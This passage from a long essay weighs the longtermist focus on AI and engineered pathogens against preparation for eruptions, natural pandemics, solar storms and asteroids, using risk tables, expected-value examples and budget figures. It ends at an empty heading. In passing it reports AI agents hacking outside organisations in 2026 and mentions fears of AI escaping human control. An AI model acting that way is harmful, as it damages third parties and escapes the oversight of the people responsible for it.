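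The last column of the table below gives Ord's estimates where he made them, and these include catastrophes short of extinction. The death tolls are much rougher than the probabilities. The toll for the 1918 influenza comes from applying the death rates of the time to today's population, and the others are order-of-magnitude estimates that allow for famine or long blackouts.

| Disaster | Chance per century | Plausible deaths today | Chance of existential catastrophe per century |
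|---|---|---|---|
| Eruption with at least Tambora's effect on climate | About 15% | Hundreds of thousands to tens of millions | Very small, except for super-eruptions |
| Super-eruption (magnitude 8 or more) | 0.6% (0.2–1.9%) | Tens of millions to billions | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemic at least as intense as 1918 | 22%, or 55% if new diseases emerge three times as often | 90–440 million, fewer with modern medicine | 1 in 10,000 |
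| Solar storm like Carrington's | 5–72% | Few if power returns within days, possibly millions if it takes many months | No known way |
| Impact by an asteroid about 60 m wide | About 10% | None in most places, up to millions in a large city | None |
| Impact by an undiscovered asteroid 1 km wide or more | 1 in 100,000 | Millions to billions | 1 in a million, including comets |

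## The objection and the pothole analogy

Critics object that longtermists watch for the one disaster that could end human history while leaving people unprepared for disasters that happen more often, much as a driver who stares at one deep pothole may steer safely around it and hit several others. A reviewer in The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* similarly complains that MacAskill treats climate change and nuclear war as "bumps on the road" compared with AI and biological weapons.

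The objection contains four claims that critics often fail to distinguish. They say that other threats are more probable than the ones longtermists fear, and that attention is limited, so one threat crowds out the rest. They also say that longtermists wrongly treat disasters short of extinction as minor, and that speculative dangers displace well-evidenced ones. A person can accept some claims and reject others. Someone might agree that a huge eruption is more likely than an AI catastrophe and still think work on AI risk should get more money.

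### Are other threats more likely?

*The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, questions whether a rogue superintelligence is the most likely cause of human extinction. CEPS accuses longtermists of an "exclusive focus on one risk" and of overlooking more tangible threats, namely climate change, another pandemic and conflict driven by disinformation. Of these, only the pandemic could be natural. The accusation of an exclusive focus is wrong about leading longtermists such as Ord, who estimated the risks from climate change and pandemics as well as from AI.

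The New York Times returned to the question in September 2026, after a researcher at Anthropic resigned over fears that AI would escape human control. *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?* (Broad and Metz, 2026) lists other dangers, including asteroids, solar eruptions, a sudden ice age, nuclear war and climate change. It quotes the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who compared an AI escaping from a laboratory and killing millions with a virus doing the same. "The worry is the virus," he said. A virus that escapes from a laboratory is not clearly a natural threat, and Etzioni was talking about millions of deaths, not extinction. Longtermists who rank engineered pathogens among the worst dangers could agree with much of what he said.

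Broad and Metz also report that Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from a pandemic at 1 in 30. That figure is for engineered pandemics and is more than 300 times his estimate for natural ones, so readers of the article could easily greatly overestimate his worry about natural disease.

Cassidy and Mani's argument does concern a natural threat, volcanic eruptions, and they published it on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many longtermists write. Such an eruption is more probable this century than an AI catastrophe is on most estimates, but it is very unlikely to cause extinction.

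### Does one threat crowd out the rest?

The New Republic's reviewer writes that intellectual and material resources are "zero-sum", so work for the far future requires sacrifices now. That is true of a fixed budget. But money that a donor gives to AI safety might otherwise have gone to a university or stayed in the bank, and then volcano monitoring would have lost nothing. To show that work on one threat takes resources from another, a critic needs evidence of what people would have done instead. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *attention on existential risk from ai likely hasn't*, complains that critics usually assert this effect without evidence.

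Narayanan and Kapoor give an example in *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*. When AI agents hacked outside organisations in the summer of 2026, it made only a few headlines. The Anthropic researcher's resignation and his predictions of extinction got far more coverage, even though Narayanan and Kapoor think the evidence for the hacking danger is much better. They argue that the media favour existential risk because it is visceral, while hacks are in the news every day.

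Their example involves two dangers from AI, so it does not show that concern about AI takes attention away from eruptions or natural disease. They also explain poor preparation for pandemics without blaming longtermists, arguing that voters reward politicians more for relief after a disaster than for preparing for one. Although they reject longtermism, they credit effective altruists with championing pandemic preparedness.

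### Are disasters short of extinction treated as minor?

In a 2022 video, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder claimed that longtermists "don't really care about famines or floods because those won't lead to extinction". Effective altruists debated her claim in the forum discussion *a critique of longtermism by popular youtube science channel*. One commenter thought she had accurately described longtermists who simply maximise expected value, and said they should admit that they care less, in the ordinary sense of the word, and explain why. The commenter added that effective altruists who focus on the present also do little about famines and floods, because they think other work does more good for the money. Another replied that a death in a flood is just as bad whatever else people choose to work on.

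The philosopher Émile Torres makes a more detailed argument in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021). Climate change will do serious harm over the next few decades and centuries. Torres argues that if the next billions of years matter most, this harm will rank low unless warming could run out of control. A century of suffering looks like almost nothing compared with the 10⁵⁸ simulated minds that Bostrom thinks the future could contain.

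Avital Balwit, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, replied that Torres had confused whether climate change is an existential risk with whether it is worth preventing. Longtermists disagree about whether it could cause extinction or permanent collapse, but both sides think its effects will be horrible and worth preventing. She conceded that they give it fewer resources than AI or engineered pathogens, partly because it already receives far more from others. Philanthropists were giving $5–9 billion to climate change, she wrote, while nuclear security had no major funder.

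Balwit also accused Torres of quoting selectively. Torres had cited Bostrom's description of a recoverable catastrophe as "a small misstep for mankind" but left out his next line, in which he suggests regarding both the collapse of civilisation and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad outcomes". Torres answered with another passage, in which Bostrom warns altruists against wasting their money on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". Torres also objected to the total view. It implies that a friend's death, apart from the grief it causes, is no worse than an equally happy person never being born, but Torres thinks the two losses are nothing alike.

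Balwit is right that people can rank one disaster below another without thinking it trivial. But much of the disagreement remains after her reply, because anyone who counts 10²⁴ future lives will still give ten million deaths almost no weight against extinction, however sorry they feel for the victims.

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the philosopher Alice Crary calls longtermists "shockingly dismissive" of dangers that could kill huge numbers of people without ending humanity. She acknowledges that they discuss asteroids, super-eruptions and exploding stars, but says they concentrate on human-made risks because they think these are more likely to cause extinction. Her main example is climate change, which is also human-made. MacAskill's best guess is that some people would survive 15 degrees of warming. Crary finds it disturbing that anyone would treat survival as the important question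 when warming could kill billions.

Crary also makes an argument that longtermists should take seriously on their own terms. Ord thinks environmental damage is more likely to cause political instability, which could lead to some other fatal disaster, than to wipe out humanity directly. Crary does not see why that makes the environment less urgent. If warming makes a world war more likely, counting only the deaths from heat and hunger understates its danger. How much this should change the ranking of risks depends on how much of the risk of war comes from warming, which is very hard to estimate.

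### Are speculative risks displacing better-known ones?

Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* describes extinction by a rogue AI as extremely unlikely and dependent on dubious assumptions. It argues that researchers can reduce the danger by working on "tangible and pressing challenges", without making existential risk a global priority. If so, some of the conflict disappears, because the same work protects people from both present and future harm. Making AI safer would not help with volcanoes, though, because preparing for a year without a summer involves separate work, such as storing food.

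James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones. They think flying is more dangerous than driving, for example, when the reverse is true. This could explain why AI frightens people more than influenza does. But death counts from roads and aircraft show that people misjudge flying, and there is no such record for AI. Hammitt's point is therefore a reason to suspect that people exaggerate the danger of AI, but it does not show that they do.

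Zack Korman, the founder of an AI security company, watched the fear of AI spread among effective altruists at Oxford. He says too many of them "interpret all events in light of this story". That should make us more cautious about their confidence, especially when they treat every new incident as confirmation, but it does not show whether the story is true.

### Where the next unit of attention should go

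Even if critics are right about which disasters are most likely, they still need to show that people should divide their attention differently. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, uses a standard formula for risk,

R = H × E × V,

where H is the probability of a hazard, E is the value of what it threatens and V is how vulnerable that is to the hazard. E × V is the damage we should expect if the hazard occurs. Benthall accepts that extinction would put an enormous amount at stake, but thinks that far more likely losses are much more mundane.

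A good driver looks wherever the next glance will reduce R the most, which is not always at the pothole with the largest R. Suppose a driver has a 20 percent chance of hitting a deep pothole, which would cost £1,000, and an 80 percent chance of hitting a shallow one, which would cost £100. The expected losses are £200 for the deep pothole and £80 for the shallow one. Each glance at a pothole halves the chance of hitting it.

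The first glance at the deep pothole saves £100 in expectation, the second £50 and the third £25. The first glance at the shallow one saves £40. A driver with time for three glances should therefore look twice at the deep pothole and once at the shallow one, which saves £190. Looking at the deep pothole all three times saves only £175, so the driver in the analogy may be making a mistake even if they are right about which pothole is more dangerous.

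Looking only at one hazard makes sense only if the last glance at it saves more than a first glance at anything else. Suppose the deep pothole were a chasm that would do £1 million of damage, with the same 20 percent chance of hitting it. The first glance would save £100,000, and each later glance would save half as much as the one before. The twelfth would still save £49. The thirteenth would save £24, which is less than a first glance at the shallow pothole would save. A driver with time for only ten glances should therefore direct all ten at the chasm.

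Making the damage a thousand times greater raised the number of glances worth taking at the hazard from two to twelve. The increase is small because each glance removes half of the remaining danger. In other cases returns may fall more slowly. If the value of the next pound falls in inverse proportion to the amount already spent on a hazard, it is best to divide the budget in proportion to R. A hazard with a thousand times the expected damage would then get a thousand times as much money, but the smaller hazard would still get some.

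Crary would reject this whole way of making decisions, even if it led to a better division of the money. She thinks that adding up wellbeing from a detached point of view hides injustice, such as climate change doing the most harm to racialised and Indigenous groups whose vulnerability has a long history. A planner could count some of these harms as extra damage, but Crary denies that such calculations can show what is wrong with the harms.

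### A toy example

We can compare an eruption with human extinction in the same way. The figures in this example are for illustration, apart from Cassidy and Mani's one-in-six chance of a major eruption this century. Suppose the eruption would kill 10 million people. The expected number of deaths is 10 million ÷ 6, or about 1.7 million. A danger that would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive has the same number of expected deaths if its probability is

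1.7 million ÷ 8.2 billion = 0.02 percent,

or about 1 in 4,900. The result depends heavily on how many people the eruption would kill.

| Deaths if the eruption happens | Expected deaths | Chance of extinction with equal expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 800,000 | 130,000 | 0.0016% |
| 10 million | 1.7 million | 0.02% |
| 100 million | 17 million | 0.2% |
| 1 billion | 170 million | 2% |

The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction was 0.38 percent, which is higher than the figure in the last column of every row except the bottom one. So a person who cares only about people now alive could still rank AI above an eruption that would kill 100 million. The estimate amounts to 31 million expected deaths, almost exactly the earlier figure for a natural pandemic as intense as the 1918 influenza. Anyone who accepts these estimates and ignores future generations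 should be about equally worried about extinction from AI and such a pandemic.

The cost of reducing each risk can reverse the order. Suppose $1 billion spent on food reserves and volcano monitoring would prevent a tenth of the deaths from the eruption that kills 10 million. It would save about 170,000 lives in expectation. Suppose also that $1 billion would remove 1 percent of the risk of extinction, as Greaves and MacAskill assume for AI.

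| Use of $1 billion | Expected lives saved, counting people now alive | Expected lives saved, counting 100 trillion future people |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing for the eruption | 170,000 | 170,000 |
| Reducing a 0.02% chance of extinction | 16,000 | 200 million |
| Reducing a 0.1% chance of extinction | 82,000 | 1 billion |
| Reducing a 0.38% chance of extinction | 310,000 | 3.8 billion |

When the chance of extinction is 0.02 percent, extinction and the eruption have the same expected deaths, but preparing for the eruption saves ten times as many people now alive as preventing extinction does. Even at 0.1 percent, where extinction has about five times as many expected deaths, preparing for the eruption is the better use of the money. At 0.38 percent, the first $1 billion should go to preventing extinction. If each further billion spent on that does half as much good as the one before, the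 second would save about 155,000 people, so it should go to preparing for the eruption instead.

Counting future people shifts the division much further toward preventing extinction. With 100 trillion future lives at stake and a 0.38 percent chance of extinction, the first $15 billion should go to preventing extinction before any money goes to the eruption. With 10²⁴ future lives, the first $48 billion should. On these assumptions, making the future ten billion times as large only about triples this amount, so a planner would often learn more from studying how quickly the returns on spending fall than from improving the estimate of future lives. The example also assumes that the eruption would leave the long-term future unharmed, which a longtermist might doubt.

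### When one danger would take everything

Some longtermist principles do recommend an almost exclusive focus on existential risk. Under Bostrom's "Maxipok" rule, people who are trying to do good impartially should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* describes a case where this goes wrong. Governments can form a strong world government that lowers the risk of extinction from 1 percent to zero, but its authoritarian control makes the whole future 5 percent less valuable. If a free future is worth 100, keeping the present system is worth 99 in expectation and the world government is worth 95. Someone who cared only about preventing existential catastrophe would still choose the world government.

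*Beyond Existential Risk* argues against what it calls the "natural thought" that strong longtermists should focus solely on existential risk. It concludes that they should also try to improve the values, institutions and distribution of power that might become permanent this century. None of this additional work involves eruptions or solar storms, so a critic could reasonably say that longtermists would still be neglecting nearer natural threats, like a driver who watches two potholes instead of one and still ignores the rest of the road.

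Fixating on one problem can also seem reasonable if solving it would solve the others. AlgorithmWatch, which studies the social effects of automated systems, quotes MacAskill and Moorhouse on the "tempting plan" of making superintelligent AI safe and then relying on it to deal with everything else. They think this makes sense in many cases. But a volcano could erupt next year, so for natural disasters the plan depends on the AI arriving first and on people having time to carry out its advice.

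The longtermist case also poses a political problem for governments. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that it "overshoots", because it implies that humanity should reduce existential risk even if this requires extreme sacrifices from people now alive. They think democratic governments cannot base their policy on it and should instead use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they say already supports doing more to prevent nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters.

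Many longtermists make a more modest claim than Maxipok. Greaves and Tarsney describe the standard case as a claim about the present marginal value of reducing a small set of risks. On that version, AI safety can be the best use of the next million dollars without being the best use of every dollar after it. The pothole analogy is a fair criticism of people who assume that the best use of the next million must also be the best use of all later money, but the standard case does not require that assumption.

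### Chasms, safety rules and other drivers

A driver who hits a pothole can replace the tyre and watch the road more carefully afterwards, but a driver who goes into a chasm gets no second chance. People learned to prepare for pandemics and solar storms partly by living through them, and they cannot learn about extinction that way. This is a good reason to give extinction more attention than its probability alone would suggest. However, the driver in the analogy can see the chasm, whereas many critics doubt that the risk of extinction is real. If it is not, attention spent on it is wasted, however bad extinction would be.

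Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, proposes that the more disastrous a possible danger would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price, a philosopher who used to direct Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and deal with the risks AI poses today. He objects that the editors were not nearly certain enough to dismiss so great a danger.

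He compares this with the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its rockets fail, but their managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of losing a shuttle, while engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests a risk limit at least as strict as commercial aviation's accident rate, which he puts at roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights.

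Price's rule puts a heavier burden of proof on people who want to set a danger aside. Emergency rooms similarly accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. If *Noema*'s "extremely unlikely" means, for example, a 1 in 10,000 chance, the danger is still far too likely to ignore by Price's standard. A critic has to roughly estimate how unlikely extinction is and explain why we should trust that estimate.

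Taken too far, the rule would make it impossible to dismiss anything. A 1-in-100,000 chance of losing seven people amounts to 0.00007 expected deaths. A technology that could kill 8.2 billion people would need a risk below about 1 in 117 trillion to be equally safe by that measure, and nobody could demonstrate that. Price uses the rule only to decide which dangers to take seriously, which leaves open how much to spend on each. By the same standard, a one-in-six chance of an eruption that could kill millions is too high to ignore. Price thinks people should work on both the immediate and the long-term risks of AI.

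A car also has only one driver, while society has many people watching for different dangers. In *Existential Risks in an Age of Science* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schliesser describes people worried about climate change and people worried about AI as two almost completely distinct groups, and finds it odd that they interact so little. If he is right, many people who worry about AI have not been drawn away from the climate movement. But his description is an impression, and separate groups can still compete for the same public money and ministers' time.

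When there are many drivers, one person can sensibly concentrate on a single danger. A volcanologist who switched to AI safety would waste years of training, and a small donor can give everything to one cause because a few thousand pounds will hardly change how much good the next pound does. A government that spends billions will use up the best opportunities in one field, so it has much more reason to spread its money. The analogy therefore fits a government or a very large foundation better than it fits an individual longtermist.

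## Whether natural threats have in fact been neglected

A critic who blames longtermism for poor preparation against natural disasters has to show that these disasters get less money or attention than the marginal value of spending on them warrants, and that longtermism is part of the reason. The first claim is well supported for pandemics and large eruptions but poorly supported for asteroids, and there is little evidence for the second.

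### What governments spend

The United States is the easiest country to check because it publishes its budgets in detail. NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025) lists $296.7 million in the agency's 2024 budget for planetary defence, which means finding dangerous asteroids and learning to deflect them, and $40.5 million for space weather, which covers solar storms. The U.S. Department of the Interior (2026) gives the figures for the US Geological Survey (USGS), whose five volcano observatories monitor about 170 potentially active volcanoes.

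| Programme | Year | Amount | What the money pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA planetary defence | 2024 | $296.7 million | Asteroid search and deflection, including $255.7 million for one telescope |
| NASA space weather | 2024 | $40.5 million | Research on solar storms and their effects |
| USGS geomagnetism | 2026 | $5.2 million | Tracking disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field |
| USGS volcano hazards | 2026 | $37.5 million | Monitoring, warnings and hazard studies for American volcanoes |
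| Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority | 2024 | About $1 billion | Vaccines, drugs and tests for outbreaks and attacks |
| Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk | 2021 | Under $30 million | Grants to outside researchers and organisations |

These sums don't all cover the same kinds of spending. The two solar-storm figures exclude spending by the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which issues the forecasts and runs its own satellites. The biomedical spending protects against both natural and engineered diseases. The AI figure, from Greaves and MacAskill, excludes any money AI companies spend on making their own systems safe.

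The asteroid budget is also unusually high currently because NASA is building NEO Surveyor, a space telescope for finding near-Earth asteroids. Excluding the telescope, NASA spent $41 million on planetary defence in 2024, only slightly more than the volcano programme gets. The White House projected that the planetary defence budget would fall from $346.3 million in 2027 to $81 million in 2028.

Even so, asteroid defence has support in both the White House and Congress. In 2025 the White House proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 47 percent, yet asked for slightly more money for planetary defence and about a third more for space weather. Congress rejected most of the cuts. *You just saved NASA's budget* (Kiraly, 2026) reports that Congress gave NEO Surveyor $300 million for 2026, compared with the $266.3 million the White House had requested. A House committee has proposed another $283.7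 million for 2027 (American Geophysical Union, 2026).

The volcano programme received $37.5 million in both 2025 and 2026, and the White House wants to cut it to $29.5 million in 2027, a drop of 21 percent. Most of the cut would fall on hazard assessments, which study what an eruption could do to the surrounding area. The cut may not happen. Villafranca (2026) reports in *FY2027 Appropriations Update* that the House committee has resisted the proposed cuts to the USGS as a whole.

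### Asteroids against eruptions

Cassidy and Mani's main complaint in *Huge volcanic eruptions* (2022), a comment article in *Nature*, is that volcano preparedness gets less funding than asteroid threats. In a University of Cambridge press release, Mani says that hundreds of millions of dollars go into asteroid threats every year, while volcano preparedness suffers from "a severe lack of global financing and coordination". The researchers call the lack of government investment "reckless". ScienceAlert reports that one of their examples of asteroid spending is NASA's DART mission, which cost about $330 million and tested whether a spacecraft could knock an asteroid off course.

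They are right about the asteroid money, and a rough calculation shows how lopsided spending is between asteroids and volcanoes. Suppose an undiscovered asteroid a kilometre wide would kill a billion people and one 140 metres wide would kill a million, which is generous because most would hit the sea or thinly populated land. At the impact rates given earlier, asteroids would cause at most 15,000 expected deaths per century, or 150 a year. Eruptions with Tambora's effect on climate would cause about 1,300 a year, using the low toll of 800,000 deaths per eruption. NEO Surveyor's $300 million is therefore $2 million for each expected annual death from asteroids. The volcano programme's $37.5 million is about $29,000 for each expected annual death from eruptions, roughly a seventieth as much.

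That still doesn't prove that eruptions are neglected, since governments may be spending too much on asteroids. More importantly, money achieves different things in the two cases. A telescope can find an asteroid decades before it hits, and NASA has shown that it can move one. Nobody can stop an eruption. A seismometer on the volcano can warn people nearby in time to save them, but it does nothing about failed harvests on another continent, and none of the programmes in the table pays to feed people through them.

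Cheap, useful measures that nobody has taken are better evidence of neglect. Cassidy and Mani report that only 27 percent of eruptions since 1950 had a seismometer nearby, and that only a third of those data are in the global database of volcanic unrest. The database therefore has readings for about one eruption in eleven. For over twenty years, volcanologists have wanted a satellite dedicated to watching volcanoes, and they sometimes depend on private companies for images. Mani told Geographical magazine that monitoring is weakest in some of the places with the most active volcanoes, such as Indonesia and the Philippines, and that governments could reduce a lot of risk there.

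When the Hunga Tonga volcano erupted in January 2022, volcanologists had no international network like the one that tracks asteroids. Mani recalls them emailing each other to ask whether the eruption was serious and whether it would affect the climate. Such a network would cost much less than a space telescope and would also help with smaller eruptions, which happen far more often.

Some of the other proposals are much more speculative. Cassidy and Mani want research into countering the aerosols from a large eruption and into manipulating magma underground to make it less explosive. Cassidy concedes that volcano geoengineering is "quite far off". A government could reasonably decline to fund much of this research and still be badly underprepared for a large eruption.

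### Eleven panels on pandemics

The case that natural threats have been neglected is strongest for pandemics, because experts repeatedly told governments what to do and how much it would cost. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that at least 11 high-level panels and commissions have recommended ways to prepare since the swine flu pandemic of 2009, and that governments never carried out most of the recommendations.

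In 2019, just before Covid, a board convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5 percent of the world economy. The board estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1–2 per person per year in most countries. Even after Covid, governments funded only a fraction of what was needed, and in 2024 an independent panel complained that they still preferred to spend money on responding to crises rather than on preventing them.

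Whether this counts as neglect depends on what the money would achieve. At $2 per person a year, preparations for 8.2 billion people would cost about $16 billion a year. If an epidemic like the 1918 influenza comes once in 400 years and would kill 140 million people today, it accounts for 350,000 expected deaths a year. If the preparations prevented a tenth of those deaths, they would save 35,000 lives a year at about $460,000 each, before counting economic benefits or protection from milder epidemics.

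American regulators commonly treat a measure as worthwhile if it saves a life for less than about $10 million. By that standard the preparations would be a bargain even if they prevented only 1 percent of the deaths, at $4.6 million each. So rich countries are neglecting pandemics by the standard they apply to road safety and air pollution. A donor comparing charities would see it differently, because malaria nets save a life for around $4,000, less than a hundredth of the cost. Governments can therefore be spending far too little on pandemics while a small donor is right to give to something else. (A donor who pays for research or lobbying that changes how governments spend might do much better than these averages.)

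### What longtermist donors have paid for

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of work on existential risk. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In a 2023 overview of AI safety funding, Stephen McAleese counted about $336 million in Open Philanthropy grants to the field, around 12 percent of everything it had given by then. Much of the rest went to global health and farm animal welfare, so even this funder put most of its money into causes with near-term benefits.

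It has also spent heavily on pandemics. It gave the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works on outbreaks of every origin, $16 million in 2017 and $19.5 million in 2019. Natural pandemics are therefore a poor example for critics who say longtermists ignore natural threats.

Critics have a better case with volcanoes and solar storms. In the 2010s Open Philanthropy's staff wrote short reviews of large eruptions, asteroids and solar storms, and the economist David Roodman studied solar storms for it at length. The foundation made none of them a main area of giving and chose engineered pathogens and AI instead, which is roughly what critics accuse longtermists of doing. But it chose after looking into the natural threats, which is hardly the same as fixating on one danger. Whether the choice was a mistake depends on how much good the money would have done.

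Longtermists have also funded work that would help after an eruption, though often with nuclear war in mind. The engineer David Denkenberger helped found the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters in 2017 to study how people could eat if smoke or dust blocked the sun for years. Its researchers study foods such as seaweed and protein grown from microbes, and much of its money has come from donors worried about existential risk. Open Philanthropy gave Pennsylvania State University about $3 million for similar research. Sulphate from a super-eruption would harm farming in much the same way as soot from burning cities, so a plan for either would help with both.

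Mani works at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where Cassidy was a visiting researcher. Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who became a major donor to AI safety, founded the centre in 2012. The best-known complaint about the neglect of volcanoes thus came from an institute set up to study existential risk. The complaint could still be true of the field as a whole. Mani told Geographical that neither existential-risk experts nor volcanologists take large eruptions seriously.

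In 2021, Open Philanthropy was spending $30 million a year on AI risk, less than half a percent of the $8–16 billion a year that the pandemic panel wanted. Spending all of that money on pandemic preparation instead would have changed hardly anything, so longtermist spending on AI cannot explain why governments failed to prepare.

Volcanoes are a harder case for longtermists. The same $30 million would have added 80 percent to the American volcano programme's budget, and it would have gone much further in countries with little monitoring. But failing to help a field is different from taking money away from it. If Open Philanthropy had dropped AI as a cause, its other grants suggest that it would have funded malaria nets long before volcano observatories.

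Longtermists may have had more effect by influencing governments than through their own grants. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risk, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. A month later Britain committed £100 million, about three times the annual American volcano budget, to a taskforce on advanced AI that soon focused on safety. Critics looking for evidence that AI safety has displaced work on natural threats should start with decisions like this one, but so far nobody has identified a volcano or pandemic programme that lost its funding to AI safety.

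### Does fear of AI crowd out other worries?

Attention could be scarce even where money isn't. The best experimental evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), a University of Zurich study of three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines that portrayed AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI (SciTechDaily, *Today's AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds*, 2025).

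The participants who saw warnings of catastrophe became more afraid of one, but they remained as concerned as before about bias, misinformation and lost jobs, and more concerned about these than about extinction. If the warnings had distracted them, their concern about present harms should have fallen. In the University of Zurich's press release, Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and treats the result as a reason to presume that claims of distraction are false.

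That conclusion is too strong. Reading a few headlines in a survey is very different from years of news coverage, and participants can worry about two things at once, whereas a minister cannot spend the same money twice. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on people treating AI as human, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but notes that they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites researchers who think influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

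An analysis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum at the end of 2023 also tried to look at institutions. Interest in extinction from AI had jumped that spring, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and hundreds of scientists and executives signed a warning, and the author checked how attention to present-day AI harms changed afterward. President Biden's October executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. People who criticize AI's present harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before. The Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and ten American philanthropies promised over $200 million for work on present harms.

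The evidence was mixed. Of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three were related to existential risk. The author also used Google searches to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other topics. Most effects were too small to distinguish from zero, but interest in copyright appeared to fall by 0.3 standard deviations and interest in the Algorithmic Justice League to rise by the same amount.

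The author, who works on AI governance and is closer to the people worried about extinction, admits that the statistical model is unrealistic and the evidence weak. The evidence also covers well under a year, and foundations often take months to approve a grant. It still makes a sudden collapse in attention to present harms look unlikely, but a slower shift could have escaped notice.

Neither piece of evidence involves natural disasters, and the results might not carry over to them. Somebody who reads that AI could kill everyone may well become more interested in other things AI can do, such as discriminate against job applicants, but has no similar reason to become more interested in volcanoes. A proper test would show people warnings about AI and then ask them to divide a fixed budget among threats that include pandemics and eruptions, though it would still measure only what voters want.

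The public also gives AI much less attention than people in the industry suppose. Narayanan and Kapoor report that only about half a percent of Americans in Gallup polls name AI or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and they suspect that many of those are thinking of issues like a local data centre. Many more people express concern when pollsters ask about AI directly. But if so few put it first, it can hardly explain why voters give little thought to volcanoes.

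If AI has taken attention from natural disasters among officials or journalists, longtermism still might not be the cause. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes the claim that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms by feeding hype and investment. Its simpler explanation is that ChatGPT led people to invest in AI, and the rapid development that followed made others worry about extinction. The same reasoning applies to eruptions. A technology that is attracting enormous investment and changing people's jobs would get heavy news coverage even if nobody had written about the far future.

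### Why governments prepare badly

The neglect began too early for longtermism to have started it, though longtermism might have made it worse later. By 2022 volcanologists had been asking for their satellite for over twenty years, beginning about fifteen years before MacAskill and Ord coined the word "longtermism". The series of ignored pandemic reports began in 2009, when hardly anyone was giving money to AI safety.

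Narayanan and Kapoor blame voters, who reward relief more than preparation, and there is good evidence for this. In a 2009 study of American counties, the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. They estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage, but a politician who wants to be re-elected has little reason to spend it.

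The asteroid budget fits this explanation poorly, because no living voter has seen a large impact, yet Congress pays for the telescope. In 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019) reports that Congress provided no money for the search at first, and that the search struggled for five years. By January 2019 astronomers had found only 40 percent of the objects. But the budget grew more than fortyfold in ten years.

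Congress has sometimes been more willing than NASA to fund asteroid detection. Popular Science's *It's not sci-fi* reports that the NEO Surveyor telescope needed $170 million for 2023, but NASA's leaders, struggling with the cost of other missions, asked for only $40 million. Congress gave them $90 million. The telescope had support from both parties, a target set by law and an agency responsible for meeting it.

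A law doesn't guarantee funding, though. Congress also authorised a national early-warning system for volcanoes in 2019, and the White House now wants to cut its budget by $2 million. Asteroid detection may be easier to get funded. A single country can build a telescope and announce that it has found 90 percent of the dangerous objects, whereas protecting the world from eruptions means paying for instruments in Indonesia every year, indefinitely.

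Volcanologists have also been reluctant to argue for more attention to large eruptions. Cassidy told Geographical that he thinks so little research has been done recently because people regard the subject as sensationalist and some scientists have been "somewhat discredited" over it. *People Need to Think Bigger About Volcanic Catastrophes*, in Eos, quotes a similar complaint that volcanologists don't discuss the risk and haven't updated the science in 20 years. Politicians are unlikely to fund preparations if experts are too embarrassed to ask for them.

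The cuts proposed for 2027 reflect the government's priorities in energy and mining rather than longtermism. The White House wants to cut the USGS's spending on natural hazards by $63.6 million, nearly a third, with the largest cut to earthquake work. It also wants to add $9 million for minerals research, and the Department of the Interior justifies its plans by citing presidential orders on energy and mining. Even the volcano programme would prioritise geothermal energy and critical minerals in volcanic areas.

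## Whether concern for the far future favours preparing for lesser disasters

A disaster from which humanity fully recovers makes little difference to the far future, however many people it kills. Longtermism therefore adds a reason to prepare for lesser disasters only if such disasters could permanently change the course of history for the worse.

### How a survivable disaster could do lasting harm

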